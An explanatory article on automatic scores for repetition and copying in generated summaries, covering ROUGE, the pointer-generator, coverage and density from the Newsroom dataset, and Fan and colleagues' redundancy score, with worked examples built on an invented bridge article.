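# Measuring Repetition and Copying in Generated Text

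## What repetition and copying mean in generated text

Programs that generate text, such as language models, often work from a source text, as when they summarize a news article or answer a question from a set of documents. Two common faults in the output are repetition, where the program writes the same thing several times, and copying, where it takes its wording directly from the source. Researchers have built automatic scores for both, most of which count runs of words that two stretches of text share. Repetition scores compare the generated text with itself, while copying scores compare it with the source.

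The source is the text that a summary or answer draws on, and the output is the text that a system generates from it. A reference summary is a person's summary of the same source, which evaluators use as a model answer. Before counting, a script splits text into tokens, usually words or parts of words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, so "the old bridge" is a 3-gram. A 2-gram is usually called a bigram. A fragment is a run of consecutive tokens, of any length, that occurs in two places being compared. A copied fragment occurs in both the output and the source, and a repeated fragment occurs more than once within the output.

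### One article, three summaries

Here is an invented article of 53 words. For counting purposes every word is one token, and capitals and punctuation don't matter.

> The town council voted on Tuesday to close the old bridge for six months. Engineers found deep cracks in two of its four supports last winter. Drivers will have to use the ring road, which adds nine minutes to the trip into town. The council expects the repairs to cost three million euros.

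A system could summarise it by copying:

> The town council voted on Tuesday to close the old bridge for six months. The council expects the repairs to cost three million euros.

Or it could reword:

> A damaged bridge will shut for half a year, forcing motorists onto a slower route.

Or it could get stuck:

> The bridge will shut for repairs. Drivers face delays. The bridge will shut for repairs.

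The copied summary consists of 24 words in two copied fragments, one of 14 words and one of 10. The reworded summary has 15 words. Only "bridge", "will" and "for" also appear in the article, and no two-word sequence from the summary does. The repetitive summary also has 15 words, 12 of which come from a six-word sequence that appears twice.

These examples show that repetition and copying can each occur without the other. The repetitive summary shares no pair of consecutive words with the article, so a script that checks only for copied phrases would not flag it. The copied summary never uses the same pair of consecutive words twice. An output can also have both faults, for instance when a system copies the same sentence twice.

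Summarisation researchers call a summary extractive if it copies from the source and abstractive if it rewords it. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) distinguishes the two by method. An extractive system assembles its summary only from passages of the source, usually whole sentences, while an abstractive one may produce words and phrases that the source lacks. Treating the two as ends of a scale is more useful for measurement, and *NEWSROOM* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018) does this for a collection of 1.3 million news articles with summaries by the publications' own writers and editors. One of its extractive examples, from a sports site, reports in the article's own phrases that Texas had offered Charlie Strong its head coaching job. An abstractive one, from *Time*, describes a South African photographer's death in Libya in mostly new wording. The paper places a summary on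 the scale using coverage, the share of the summary's tokens that lie in copied fragments, and density, which gives long fragments extra weight.

Faithfulness is a separate property. An output is faithful if it contains only what the source supports. The reworded bridge summary is faithful because the cracks support "damaged", the six months support "half a year", and the nine extra minutes support "slower". If it had said "a collapsed bridge", it would have been unfaithful, but counting shared words would not have revealed the problem, since "collapsed" and "damaged" are equally new. Rewording can also introduce less obvious errors. *TalkLess* (2025), which describes a tool for shortening recorded speech, illustrates the extractive and abstractive styles with an example. The extractive version has two sentences, one giving a 9 AM start for a meeting and the other a 20% budget overrun. The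 abstractive version is "The 9 AM meeting revealed a 20% budget overrun." It is shorter and reads better, but the two extracted sentences don't establish that the overrun came up at the meeting.

### ROUGE, and why it misses both faults

For most of the period in question the standard automatic score for summaries was ROUGE, which Lin, in *ROUGE*, introduced in 2004. Human judging was expensive (Lin puts even a simple large-scale evaluation at over 3,000 hours of work), so ROUGE replaces the judge with a count of overlap between the output and one or more reference summaries. The basic version is a recall:

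ROUGE-N = (n-grams of the reference that also occur in the output) ÷ (all n-grams of the reference)

Lin's example uses "police killed the gunman" as the reference. The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one of its three bigrams, "the gunman", so both get a ROUGE-2 score of 1/3, though the second reverses who killed whom. A variant called ROUGE-L does better here. It uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. The sentence with the right meaning scores 3/4 and the other scores 2/4.

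ROUGE's formula doesn't include the source, so it can't measure copying as such. It also doesn't compare the output with itself. Suppose a person had summarised the bridge article as "The old bridge will close for six months of repairs", which has nine bigrams. With this as the reference, the copied summary matches four of them and scores 0.44. The reworded and repetitive summaries each match only "bridge will" and score 0.11. Deleting the repetitive summary's third sentence doesn't change its score. A different reference would change these numbers, but the pattern is fairly typical.

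Many papers report ROUGE F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the output's n-grams that match. Repetition lowers this score. The repetitive summary's F1 is 0.09 with the extra sentence and 0.12 without it. But any other six words that added no match would have lowered it just as much, so a reader can't conclude from the drop that the summary repeats itself.

The problem is worse with copying, because ROUGE tends to favour it. See and colleagues give the example of an article on people smuggling whose reference summary is "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring". The summary "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would also be good, but it scores zero. A point can be phrased in many valid ways and there is usually only one reference, so on average a system scores higher by keeping the article's wording than by guessing the reference's. On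 their news data, taking the first three sentences of each article scored 40.34 on ROUGE-1, slightly higher than their best model.

### Why 2017 and 2018

Copying was hardly worth measuring when nearly every summariser was built to extract its text from the source. That changed with sequence-to-sequence models, in which one neural network reads the source and another writes the output word by word. Before each word, an attention mechanism spreads weights over the source words, which amounts to choosing where to look. These models could phrase things freely, but they did it badly. See and colleagues print an example about Muhammadu Buhari's election as president of Nigeria. In the source, he is confident of thwarting criminals. The plain sequence-to-sequence model replaced the rare word "thwart" with "destabilize" and wrote of a plan to "destabilize nigeria's economy". It couldn't produce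 Buhari's name because the name was missing from its fixed vocabulary. By its third sentence it was repeating itself about Nigeria.

Their remedy for the errors was the pointer-generator, a model that can either generate a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the source. At each step it computes a number between 0 and 1, the generation probability p_gen, and mixes the two options:

P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × (total attention on occurrences of w in the source)

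If P_vocab for "thwart" is only 0.01 but 60% of the attention is on that word in the article, then with p_gen at 0.17 the final probability is 0.17 × 0.01 + 0.83 × 0.6, or about 0.50, and the model will very likely write "thwart". A name outside the vocabulary has a P_vocab of zero, but the model can still copy it from the article because the second term depends only on attention.

See and colleagues measured how likely their model was to generate a word from its vocabulary rather than copy one from the article. This probability rose from about 0.30 to 0.53 during training, but averaged only 0.17 when the trained model wrote summaries. They attribute the drop to the model being given each word of the reference summary during training, whereas at test time it has to continue from its own words and copies much more. The final model copied whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with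 1.3% for the human references, and much of the rest consisted of source sentences cut short or joined together. The plain model, which could not copy, produced more new n-grams, but many were mistakes such as "destabilize", so a high count of new n-grams does not by itself indicate a good summary.

Stitching copied fragments together can produce a claim that isn't in the source. One pointer-generator summary of the Buhari story has him planning to "aggressively fight corruption in the northeast part of nigeria", which joins two fragments copied from the article. See and colleagues label the summary accurate, but in the article he wants to curb violence in the northeast, and the corruption is nationwide.

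Copying did not reduce repetition, which remained very common. With a second device, called coverage, the model keeps a running total of the attention each source word has received and is penalized in training for returning to the same place. This is unrelated to coverage in the sense of the share of copied tokens. With about 1% extra training time, the number of duplicate n-grams fell to roughly the level of human summaries, and ROUGE-1 rose from 36.44 to 39.53.

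By 2018 the field had a strong summarization model, the pointer-generator, that mostly avoided errors by rewriting very little, and the standard score, ROUGE, did not penalize this. In *Robust Neural Abstractive Summarization Systems and Evaluation against Adversarial Information*, Fan, Yu and Wang (2018) confirmed experimentally that the pointer-generator's summaries were nearly extractive. Alongside ROUGE, they reported extractiveness and redundancy. They measured extractiveness, or how much of the article a summary reuses verbatim, with the density measure from Grusky and colleagues. For redundancy, or how much a summary repeats itself, they devised a score that increases with the length and frequency of repeated fragments.

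According to *Abstractive and mixed summarization for long-single documents* (2020), the pointer-generator with its repetition penalty was the state of the art until models based on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, scored higher on ROUGE. Copying and repetition both persisted in newer models. *Not too long do read* (2025) compared one-line summaries of scientific papers by researchers and by language models, and the researchers used more n-grams absent from the abstract than any of the models did. Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed especially close to the source wording. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, report that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, still sometimes repeat a line until they reach their token limit, even in the middle of reasoning or structured data. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat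 Yourself*, also found verbatim loops in a model with 120 billion parameters, though less often than in smaller models.

### When repeating and copying are right

Much repetition is appropriate. Songs have refrains, a report on one company keeps using the company's name, and a transcript puts the speaker's label before every line. Weidmann and colleagues included prompts of this kind in their tests, along with tasks that require copying a passage exactly, because a crude fix for loops would damage the output. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, increased a setting that makes a model less likely to reuse any token. At a high value, the stock refusal "I cannot help with that" became "I cannot help with thus".

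The threshold for repetition is partly a matter of convention. The labelling instructions in *Right On Q* (2026), a paper on compressed reasoning models, count a response as looping if one unit appears about eight or more times in a row, verbatim or with trivial changes, or if the repetitive stretch reaches about 1,000 characters. They exclude headings, tables that work through distinct cases and stop, final answers that restate the solution once, and repeated derivations in different words, even pointless ones.

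The allowance for trivial changes matters because a script that looks only for long identical stretches can miss a loop. Lazaridis and colleagues asked a small Gemma 4 model for the 88 constellations and got a mostly correct list up to number 47. Every entry after that was Volans, though the numbering continued correctly to 88. Any reader would call this a loop, but because the number changes on each line, no exactly repeated run extends from one entry into the next.

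Copying is sometimes appropriate. Quotations must match the original, and names and figures should too. A writer who reworded every sentence of the bridge article would probably still keep "three million euros" unchanged. *TalkLess* notes that extractive summaries are popular in reading tools where the original phrasing matters. Professional writers also copy, to very different degrees. Among the publishers that Grusky and colleagues examined, BuzzFeed's summaries seldom contained long copied fragments and often used words absent from the article, while other outlets copied far more.

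## Finding copied fragments and computing coverage and density

Grusky and colleagues needed a score for every summary to compare publishers that copy to different degrees. Any such score depends on how a script divides the summary into copied fragments. Their method is greedy, meaning that the script takes the longest match available at each step and never revises that choice. The script reads the summary from left to right. At the first word, it searches the whole source for the longest run of words that matches the summary from that point on. If it finds a match, it records the run as a copied fragment and continues at the word after it. If the source doesn't contain the word, the script treats it as new and moves to the next word.

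Here is a summary of the bridge article that copies some phrases and changes others:

> The council voted to close the old bridge after engineers found cracks.

| Start at word | Longest run that is also in the article | Length | Continue at word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the council | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | voted | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | to close the old bridge | 5 | 9 |
| 9 | none ("after" is new) | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | engineers found | 2 | 12 |
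| 12 | cracks | 1 | end |

The article contains "town council voted" but not "the council voted", so the longest match at the start is "the council", from the article's last sentence, and "voted" becomes a separate fragment. Fragments can come from anywhere in the source and in any order.

### From fragments to scores

Write |f| for the length of a copied fragment and |S| for the length of the output, both in tokens. Then:

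coverage = Σ|f| ÷ |S|

density = Σ|f|² ÷ |S|

The summary above has coverage (2 + 1 + 5 + 2 + 1) ÷ 12 = 0.92 and density (4 + 1 + 25 + 4 + 1) ÷ 12 = 2.92. The paper's example, a 10-word summary with copied fragments of 3 and 4 words, has coverage (3 + 4) ÷ 10 = 0.7 and density (9 + 16) ÷ 10 = 2.5.

Density squares the length of each fragment because it is an average over words. Each word in the output scores the length of the fragment it belongs to, and new words score zero, so a fragment of n words adds n² to the total. In the paper's example, three words score 3, four score 4 and three score 0, which gives a density of 25/10, or 2.5.

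Grusky and colleagues also report a compression ratio, the length of the source divided by the length of the output. These are the scores for the mixed summary and the three earlier summaries of the 53-word bridge article:

| Summary | Copied fragments | Coverage | Density | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 14 and 10 words | 1.00 | 12.33 | 2.2 |
| Mixed | 5, 2, 2, 1 and 1 words | 0.92 | 2.92 | 4.4 |
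| Reworded | three single words | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.5 |
| Repetitive | eleven single words | 0.73 | 0.73 | 3.5 |

The repetitive summary has a coverage of 0.73 even though it copies no phrase from the article. Words like "the", "will" and "for" occur in almost any article, and each one counts as a fragment of length 1. Any output word that occurs in the source belongs to some fragment, so coverage is the share of output words that also occur in the source, regardless of their order.

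Density, unlike coverage, depends on the order of the copied words. If a summary consists only of the sentence "The council expects the repairs to cost three million euros", copied from the article, both measures reach their maximum for ten words, with a coverage of 1 and a density of 10. With the same words in reverse order, "euros million three cost to repairs the expects council the", coverage is still 1, but density drops to 1 because no two adjacent words appear together in that order in the article.

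Word order matters to Grusky and colleagues because copied words can form a claim that the article doesn't make, as in the Buhari summary. "The council voted to close the town for nine months" is false, though it uses only words from the bridge article. Its coverage is 1 and its density is 1.8. A low density doesn't show that a sentence is false, but it does show that a coverage of 1 is weak evidence that the source makes the same statement.

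Squaring the fragment lengths also makes density sensitive to small edits, especially near the middle of a fragment. The article's 14-word opening sentence, copied whole, has a density of 14. If the writer changes its first word from "The" to "A", a 13-word fragment remains and density falls to 12.1. If the writer instead changes "old" to "ageing", the sentence splits into fragments of 9 and 4 words and density falls to 6.9. Coverage is 0.93 after either edit. A system that copies sentences but changes one word in the middle of each can therefore halve its density.

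The greedy method also doesn't always find the division with the highest density. Suppose the source is "a b x b c d e" and the output is "a b c d e". The script takes "a b" and then "c d e", for a density of 13 ÷ 5 = 2.6. Cutting after "a" would give the fragments "a" and "b c d e", for a density of 17 ÷ 5 = 3.4. The choice of division doesn't affect coverage, because every output word that appears in the source is counted either way.

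### A score without a ceiling

Coverage ranges from 0 to 1, while the maximum density is the output's length in words. An output of n words copied in one piece has a density of n² ÷ n, or n, so a 40-word output copied this way scores 40 and a 400-word output scores 400.

*DaNewsroom* (Varab and Schluter, 2020) applies the same measures to 1.1 million pairs of Danish news articles and summaries. Only 43.4% of the pairs have a density below 5, while 98.6% are below 50. The remaining 16,000 or so pairs must have summaries of at least 50 tokens, since density can't exceed summary length. Varab and Schluter saw two clusters, one of long summaries taken almost entirely from the article and one of summaries that copy fairly long runs but not whole sentences. They thought the second cluster looked particularly high in quality.

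A score between 0 and 1 would be easier to read, and Bommasani and Cardie (2020), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Summarization Datasets*, define one. They raise fragment lengths to any power p, and divide by the output length raised to the same power:

abstractivity = 1 − Σ|f|ᵖ ÷ |S|ᵖ

With p = 1, the setting they use, this is 1 minus coverage. With p = 2, it resembles density but divides by |S| twice, so the paper's 10-word example would get 1 − 25 ÷ 100 = 0.75.

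However, the extra division can give a fully copied output an abstractivity score above 0. At p = 2, one copied 20-word sentence correctly scores 0, but two copied 20-word sentences from different parts of the article score 1 − 800 ÷ 1,600 = 0.5. Density is 20 in both cases. MINT, a later abstractiveness score that also runs from 0 to 1, instead combines n-gram overlap with the longest common subsequence.

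### The printed procedure and the released code

Grusky and colleagues published pseudocode for the matching procedure and a Python package that computes the scores. A line-by-line implementation of the pseudocode produces scores that differ from the package's, for reasons that are easy to check by hand.

One discrepancy is that the pseudocode misses one-word matches. It replaces the best run found so far only if that run is shorter than the new run's length minus one. Before any run is found, the best length is 0, so a one-word match fails the test (0 < 0) and isn't recorded. On the mixed bridge summary, this omits "voted" and "cracks", which lowers coverage from 0.92 to 0.75 and density from 2.92 to 2.75. On the reworded summary, both scores fall to zero.

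The same test also rejects a run that beats the best so far by exactly one word. With the source "a b x a b c" and the output "a b c", the pseudocode keeps "a b", ignores the full match later in the source, and then discards "c" because it is a single word. Density is 1.33 instead of 3.

The "minus one" in the pseudocode is almost certainly a mistake. In the body of the paper, the authors say they prefer the longest run at each step, and they describe a summary with many individual words from the article as having high coverage, which would be impossible if individual words didn't count. The package accepts any run longer than the best so far, starting from zero, so it counts single words. Deleting the "minus one" makes the pseudocode match the package on this point.

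Another discrepancy affects outputs that use a fragment twice. The paper collects the fragments in a set, which holds each member only once. Suppose an output consists of the article's 14-word opening sentence copied twice. If both copies count, coverage is 1 and density is 14. If the set keeps only one, the repetition halves both scores, to 0.5 and 7.

The set also drops repeats of ordinary words. In the repetitive bridge summary, "the", "bridge", "will", "for" and "repairs" each occur twice, and counting them once would cut coverage from 0.73 to 0.40. But the paper's prose defines coverage as the percentage of summary words that belong to a fragment, which requires counting every occurrence. The package does this by keeping the fragments in a list with their positions.

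Both versions have a third problem. After the script matches a run in the source, it resumes its search at the end of that run, so it can miss a longer match that starts inside the run. With the source "a a a b" and the output "a a b", the script starts at the first "a" of the source, matches "a a", and jumps to the third "a". There it can match only one word, because the next word is "b" in the source but "a" in the output. It therefore records "a a" and "b" as separate fragments, and the package gives a density of 5 ÷ 3 = 1.67. The longest match is the whole output, starting at the second "a" of the source, so the density should be 3.

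The jump rarely hides a longer match in edited news, because the source would have to contain at least two copies of some unit in a row, followed by at least the start of a third. An example is the source "no no no thanks" with the output "no no thanks". Such repetition does occur in song lyrics, raw transcripts, and text where a language model got stuck repeating itself.

A program can avoid the problem by computing the exact length of the longest match at every position. *Matching statistics*, by Lipták, Masillo and Puglisi, surveys ways to compute these lengths, which are called matching statistics. For "a a b" against "a a a b" they are 3, 2 and 1, and the greedy script would need only the 3. Speed is not much of a problem for short texts with either method. The average summary in the Newsroom collection has about 27 words and the average article about 659, so a script that tries every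 pair of starting points in texts of that length has fewer than 18,000 to try.

### What the measures showed about news summaries

Newsroom's 1,321,995 summaries are short descriptions that 38 publishers put in their web pages' metadata for search engines and social media. Grusky and colleagues gathered them from pages the Internet Archive saved between 1998 and 2017.

Newsroom excludes pairs in which the summary and article share a large amount of exactly matching text, because many websites automatically reuse an article's first paragraph as its description. The dataset therefore understates how often publishers' descriptions are plain copies, and its highest densities come from people who chose to copy.

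Plots of coverage against density showed a different pattern for each publisher, and compression accounted for part of the difference. Publishers whose summaries were long relative to their articles mixed copying and rewording in many proportions, while those that compressed more kept to a narrower range.

Grusky and colleagues made the same plots for three older datasets. One of these, CNN/Daily Mail, was the usual benchmark at the time, and it had higher coverage and density than any other dataset or any single Newsroom publisher. It began as a question-answering dataset, and its "summaries" are the bullet points that accompany articles on the two news sites, joined together. See and colleagues trained and tested the pointer-generator on this dataset, so a model that mostly copies had learned from the most extractive references that Grusky and colleagues looked at.

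Plots don't give exact values, but we can estimate coverage from one of the paper's baselines. This baseline takes the reference summary and returns, in order, only the fragments that also appear in the article. All of its words come from the reference, so its precision is 1, its recall equals the coverage c, and its ROUGE-1 F1 is 2c ÷ (1 + c). The reported score of 88.46 on Newsroom corresponds to a coverage of about 0.79, and 93.36 on CNN/Daily Mail corresponds to about 0.88. In a study of ten datasets, Bommasani and Cardie measured abstractivity of 0.191 on Newsroom and 0.135 on CNN/Daily Mail, which means coverage of 0.81 and 0.87. These values are close enough to trust the estimates roughly.

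The two datasets differ little in coverage, which is another reason to look at density. Grusky and colleagues sort Newsroom into extractive, mixed and abstractive subsets by density. On the abstractive subset, the same baseline scores 73.43, which corresponds to a coverage of about 0.58, so more than half the words in even these summaries occur somewhere in the article.

Using an article's first three sentences as its summary scores 53.05 on ROUGE-1 for Newsroom's extractive subset, 25.15 for the mixed one and 13.69 for the abstractive one. A pointer-generator that Grusky and colleagues trained on Newsroom scored 39.11, 25.48 and 14.66. The trained model did much worse on the extractive subset, where the reference summaries copy the most, and slightly better on the other two. Much of an apparently strong ROUGE result for copying therefore comes from the choice of dataset.

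Bommasani and Cardie similarly argue that CNN/Daily Mail is a poor choice for developing systems that are meant to reword. Of their ten datasets, only PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers and their abstracts, was less abstractive, at 0.122. The most abstractive, at 0.384, was a set of Reddit posts with the writers' own summaries. They also argue that researchers should judge whether a system is abstractive by what it writes, not by whether it could in principle produce new words.

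Bommasani and Cardie disagree with Grusky and colleagues about the New York Times corpus, whose summaries were written by library scientists. Grusky and colleagues found it skewed toward extraction and recommended it for extractive systems. Bommasani and Cardie gave it an abstractivity of 0.249, higher than Newsroom's, and recommended Newsroom for extractive systems instead. They may disagree partly because Bommasani and Cardie's figure depends only on coverage, while Grusky and colleagues also considered density.

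### Several sources at once

The formulas assume one source, but many tasks have several, such as summarising all the coverage of an event. The documents are usually joined into one long text. *Multi-News* (Fabbri, Li and colleagues, 2019) did this for 56,216 summaries, each written by a news site's editors from 2 to 10 articles, and found them about as extractive as those of CNN/Daily Mail.

Joining documents raises coverage whether or not the writer used them all, because a longer source contains more different words. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Document Summarization Dataset from the Wikipedia Current Events Portal* (Gholipour Ghalandari, Hokamp and colleagues, 2020), the summaries are short accounts of news events by Wikipedia's editors, who usually linked to a single article for each. Coverage rose when the researchers added related articles from a web archive, up to an average of 235 per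 event, although the summaries were unchanged and their writers may never have seen the added articles. Long copied runs remained less common than in Multi-News, which the researchers attributed to the short format and Wikipedia's editing guidelines.

Shi, Joshi and Zettlemoyer (2021), in *DESCGEN*, also report high coverage and low density in short descriptions of entities such as people, companies and fictional characters. The descriptions come from Wikipedia and the fan encyclopedia site Fandom, and each has nine source documents on average. They conclude that the data is much more abstractive than CNN/Daily Mail or Multi-News.

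The low density supports their claim. The high coverage is partly a result of their filtering. They had dropped every description with fewer than 60% of its words in the source documents, which is very nearly the same as requiring a coverage of at least 0.6.

### Density in current evaluation tools

Evaluation tools still use these measures. The *Lighteval documentation*, for Hugging Face's toolkit for evaluating language models, lists coverage, density and compression under "extractiveness" and credits the 2018 paper. IBM sells evaluation tools that include density for summaries and for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and answers from them, but compression only for summaries. IBM's *Compression evaluation metric* uses the same ratio of source words to output words.

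IBM's *Density evaluation metric*, updated in July 2025, gives the range as greater than 0 with no upper limit, but an output that shares no words with its source scores exactly 0. The missing upper limit is a bigger problem because users have to interpret each score relative to the output's length. A density of 40 for a 40-word summary means that the entire text is one copied passage. For a 400-word answer, the same score could come from a single copied passage of about 126 words, with no other copying.

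## Scoring repeated fragments by length and frequency

Density compares an output with its source. Fan and colleagues adapted it to compare an output with itself, which turns it into a score for repetition:

redundancy = Σ (#f × |f|)² ÷ |S|

As before, |S| is the length of the output in tokens. The sum runs over fragments of at least three tokens that occur more than once in the output. For each fragment f, |f| is its length and #f is the number of times it occurs. Lower scores are better, and an output with no such fragment scores 0.

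The repetitive bridge summary has 15 words and contains "the bridge will shut for repairs" twice, so it scores (2 × 6)² ÷ 15 = 9.6. The copied and reworded summaries both score 0.

### From density to redundancy

A repetition score has to be based only on runs of words that occur in two different places in the output. If density were used unchanged, with the output as its own source, the whole output would match itself and the score would always equal the output's length.

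A repetition score also has to account for how often each fragment occurs. Density gives each word a score equal to the length of the fragment it belongs to. The direct equivalent for repetition would be Σ #f × |f|² ÷ |S|, since a fragment that occurs #f times takes up #f × |f| words and each of them scores |f|. In the bridge summary, 12 words would score 6 each, for a total of 72 ÷ 15 = 4.8. Fan and colleagues square the frequency too. Each word then scores the total number of words in all occurrences of its fragment, which is 12 here, and the result doubles to 9.6. They reason that longer fragments and more frequent repetition should both raise the penalty.

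Lin had already used squaring in ROUGE-W, a variant of ROUGE-L that gives extra credit for consecutive matches. Its weighting function f must satisfy f(x + y) > f(x) + f(y), as k² does, so that one long run is worth more than the same words in pieces. In Lin's example, two candidates each share four letters with a seven-letter reference. ROUGE-L scores them equally, but ROUGE-W gives 0.571 to the one with four consecutive letters and 0.286 to the one with scattered letters.

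#f includes the first occurrence, which is arguably not a repeat at all. *XL-Sum* (2021), a collection of summaries in 44 languages, comes with a redundancy measure that counts only the extra occurrences, f − 1 for each n-gram. Putting #f − 1 into Fan and colleagues' formula would lower the bridge summary's score from 9.6 to 36 ÷ 15 = 2.4. It would also make a third occurrence count for more. Going from two occurrences to three multiplies a fragment's contribution by 2.25 under the published formula, but by 4 if only the extra ones count.

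The three-token minimum keeps ordinary words out of the score. The copied bridge summary uses "the" four times and "council" and "to" twice each. Without the minimum, the summary would score (16 + 4 + 4) ÷ 24 = 1, though few readers would call it repetitive.

Fan and colleagues illustrate their intuition with two short examples, given for a related penalty that they apply while the model is writing. The bad one, "the Senate proposed a tax bill; the Senate proposed a tax bill", has 12 words without punctuation and scores (2 × 6)² ÷ 12 = 12. The milder one ends after the second "Senate proposed", so it repeats only two words and scores 0. Without the minimum fragment length, it would score (2 × 2)² ÷ 8 = 2.

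The minimum makes the score jump. If the second clause is "the Senate proposed", which repeats one more word than the milder example, the score goes from 0 to 36 ÷ 9 = 4. Repeating four words gives 6.4, and repeating five gives 9.1.

Some repetition that readers would notice falls below the minimum length. If only words are counted, the Gemma model's constellation loop adds nothing to the score, because only a single word repeats from one entry to the next. Harmless repetition can also raise the score. One of the paper's sample articles is about a New York church called Our Lady Queen of Angels, and a 30-word summary that used the full name twice and repeated nothing else would score 100 ÷ 30 = 3.3.

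### Which repeats enter the sum

The formula doesn't determine the score by itself, because every long repeat contains shorter ones. "The Senate proposed a tax bill" contains two runs of five words, three of four words and four of three words, and each of these also occurs twice in the example. If they all counted, the sum would be:

4 × (1 × 36 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 16 + 4 × 9) = 680

Dividing by 12 gives 56.7, almost five times the score from the longest fragment alone. The main text of the paper describes only a set of fragments that repeat within the summary, which fits either reading. An appendix settles the matter with a procedure:

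1. Find all repeated runs and keep those of three or more tokens.
2. Sort them by number of occurrences, most first. Among runs with equal counts, put the longest first.
3. Go down the list and accept each run, unless it contains an accepted run or an accepted run contains it.

In the Senate example every run occurs twice, so the six-word run comes first and rules out all the others. The score is therefore 12.

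The procedure puts frequency ahead of length, as noted in the appendix, so a short phrase can displace a much longer repeat that contains it. Suppose an output consists of the bridge article's 14-word opening sentence copied twice. Its redundancy is 28² ÷ 28 = 28. If the sentence "Drivers will miss the old bridge" is added, the phrase "the old bridge" occurs three times and goes to the top of the list. The script then rejects the 14-word sentence because it contains that phrase.

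The score depends on how the programmer reads step 1. The largest pieces of the sentence that don't contain the whole phrase are its first ten words, up to "old", and its last five, from "old" on. Including both gives a total of 9² + 20² + 10² = 581 and a score of 17.1 for the 34 words. But the paper finds the runs with a suffix tree, which stores every ending of a text and merges their shared beginnings. The tree branches where a run continues differently in different places. The ten-word piece is followed by "bridge" both times, so it isn't at a branching point. A script that lists only the branching points would miss it and return (81 + 100) ÷ 34 = 5.3.

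In either case, a reader would see a whole sentence written twice. Without the displacement, the score would be 784 ÷ 34 = 23.1. It seems odd that an extra repetition can reduce a repetition score this much, and accepting the longest runs first would avoid the problem. Another option is to start with a frequent phrase and then recover the full repeat around it, as *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) does to detect degenerate text. Its script finds the most frequent n-gram, then takes the text from one occurrence to the next as the repeated segment.

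The appendix also doesn't specify whether occurrences may overlap, which affects the scores of loops. Suppose an output consists of the word "bridge" six times. The run "bridge bridge bridge" starts at the first, second, third and fourth words, so a suffix tree counts four occurrences, and the score is (4 × 3)² ÷ 6 = 24. Counting only non-overlapping occurrences gives two, and a score of 6.

If the repeats don't overlap, they can't take up more words than the output has, so the score can't exceed the output's length. Density has the same ceiling. This limit doesn't apply when repeats overlap. A single word repeated 100 times would score 864, so one or two such outputs could dominate a system's average.

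### What the score weighs

The formula squares the product of length and frequency, so a fragment's contribution depends only on how many words its occurrences take up in total. The table compares this formula with the direct equivalent of density, which squares only the length. The figures are the sums before division by |S|.

| Repeats in the output | Words involved | Length and frequency squared | Only length squared |
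|---|---|---|---|
| One 3-word fragment, four times | 12 | 144 | 36 |
| One 4-word fragment, three times | 12 | 144 | 48 |
| One 6-word fragment, twice | 12 | 144 | 72 |
| Two different 3-word fragments, twice each | 12 | 72 | 36 |

Fan and colleagues give the first three rows the same score. Doubling the length of a fragment quadruples its contribution, and so does doubling its frequency. Length is therefore penalized no more heavily than frequency, although the paper's Senate examples might suggest that it is. If only the length is squared, doubling the frequency only doubles the contribution, and the six-word clause written twice counts twice as much as the three-word phrase written four times.

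Whether to square the frequency depends on the fault one wants to catch. A model stuck in a loop repeats fragments many times, and squaring the frequency makes the loop stand out. In an ordinary summary, though, a three-word phrase that occurs four times is quite likely to be a name, while a six-word clause that occurs twice is probably a mistake, so squaring only the length seems closer to what a reader would object to.

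*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines a repetition rate that raises the frequency of each n-gram to an adjustable power but fixes the n-gram's length in advance. A longer repeat counts for more only because it contains more n-grams.

In the last row of the table, length does affect Fan and colleagues' score. Splitting a repeat into two different fragments halves the sum, even though the number of words is the same. A small change in wording can therefore hide most of a repetition. If the second Senate clause reads "the Senate proposed one tax bill", only "the Senate proposed" still counts, since "tax bill" is too short, and the score drops from 12 to 3. Density has the same weakness as a measure of copying.

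Squaring the frequency also makes the score depend on the length of the output, despite the division by |S|. Suppose a writer uses a three-word stock phrase once every 500 words. In a text of 1,000 words, the phrase occurs twice and adds 6² ÷ 1,000 = 0.036 to the score. In a text of 100,000 words, it occurs 200 times and adds 600² ÷ 100,000 = 3.6, a hundred times as much, although the phrase is used at the same rate. If only the length were squared, the phrase would add 0.018 in both texts.

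Long texts by people contain a good deal of exact repetition. Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, counted repeated runs of characters in Margaret Pedler's novel *The Hermit of Far End*, which has 586,533 characters, and found runs of nearly 60 characters that occurred more than once. When the text was shuffled, the number of repeats fell sharply as the runs got longer. Fan and colleagues designed their score for summaries of a few dozen words, where stock phrases have little chance to recur, so using it to compare a 60-word summary with a 2,000-word answer would be misleading.

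Papers define redundancy differently, so their figures may not be comparable. *An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization* (2022) defines it as the average ROUGE-L F1 between all pairs of sentences in a summary. The repetitive bridge summary has three sentences, which form three pairs. One pair is identical and scores 1, and the other two share no words and score 0. The summary's redundancy is therefore 0.33 by this definition, but 9.6 by Fan and colleagues' definition.

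### Scores for the 2018 systems

See and colleagues print three summaries of the Buhari story. The one from the plain sequence-to-sequence (seq2seq) model is 41 words long. Its first two sentences share an 11-token run, a marker for an unknown word followed by "says his administration is confident it will be able to". The two occurrences total 22 tokens, so the redundancy score is 22² ÷ 41 = 11.8.

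The pointer-generator's 43-word summary has two sentences ending in "in the northeast part of nigeria", and the sentence after each of them begins with "he says". If the script ignores punctuation, it counts an eight-word repeat across the sentence boundary, and the score is 16² ÷ 43 = 6.0. If fragments have to stop at the end of a sentence, the repeat is six words long and the score is 12² ÷ 43 = 3.3. The summary from the version with the coverage mechanism, See and colleagues' remedy for repetition, repeats no sequence of three words and scores 0.

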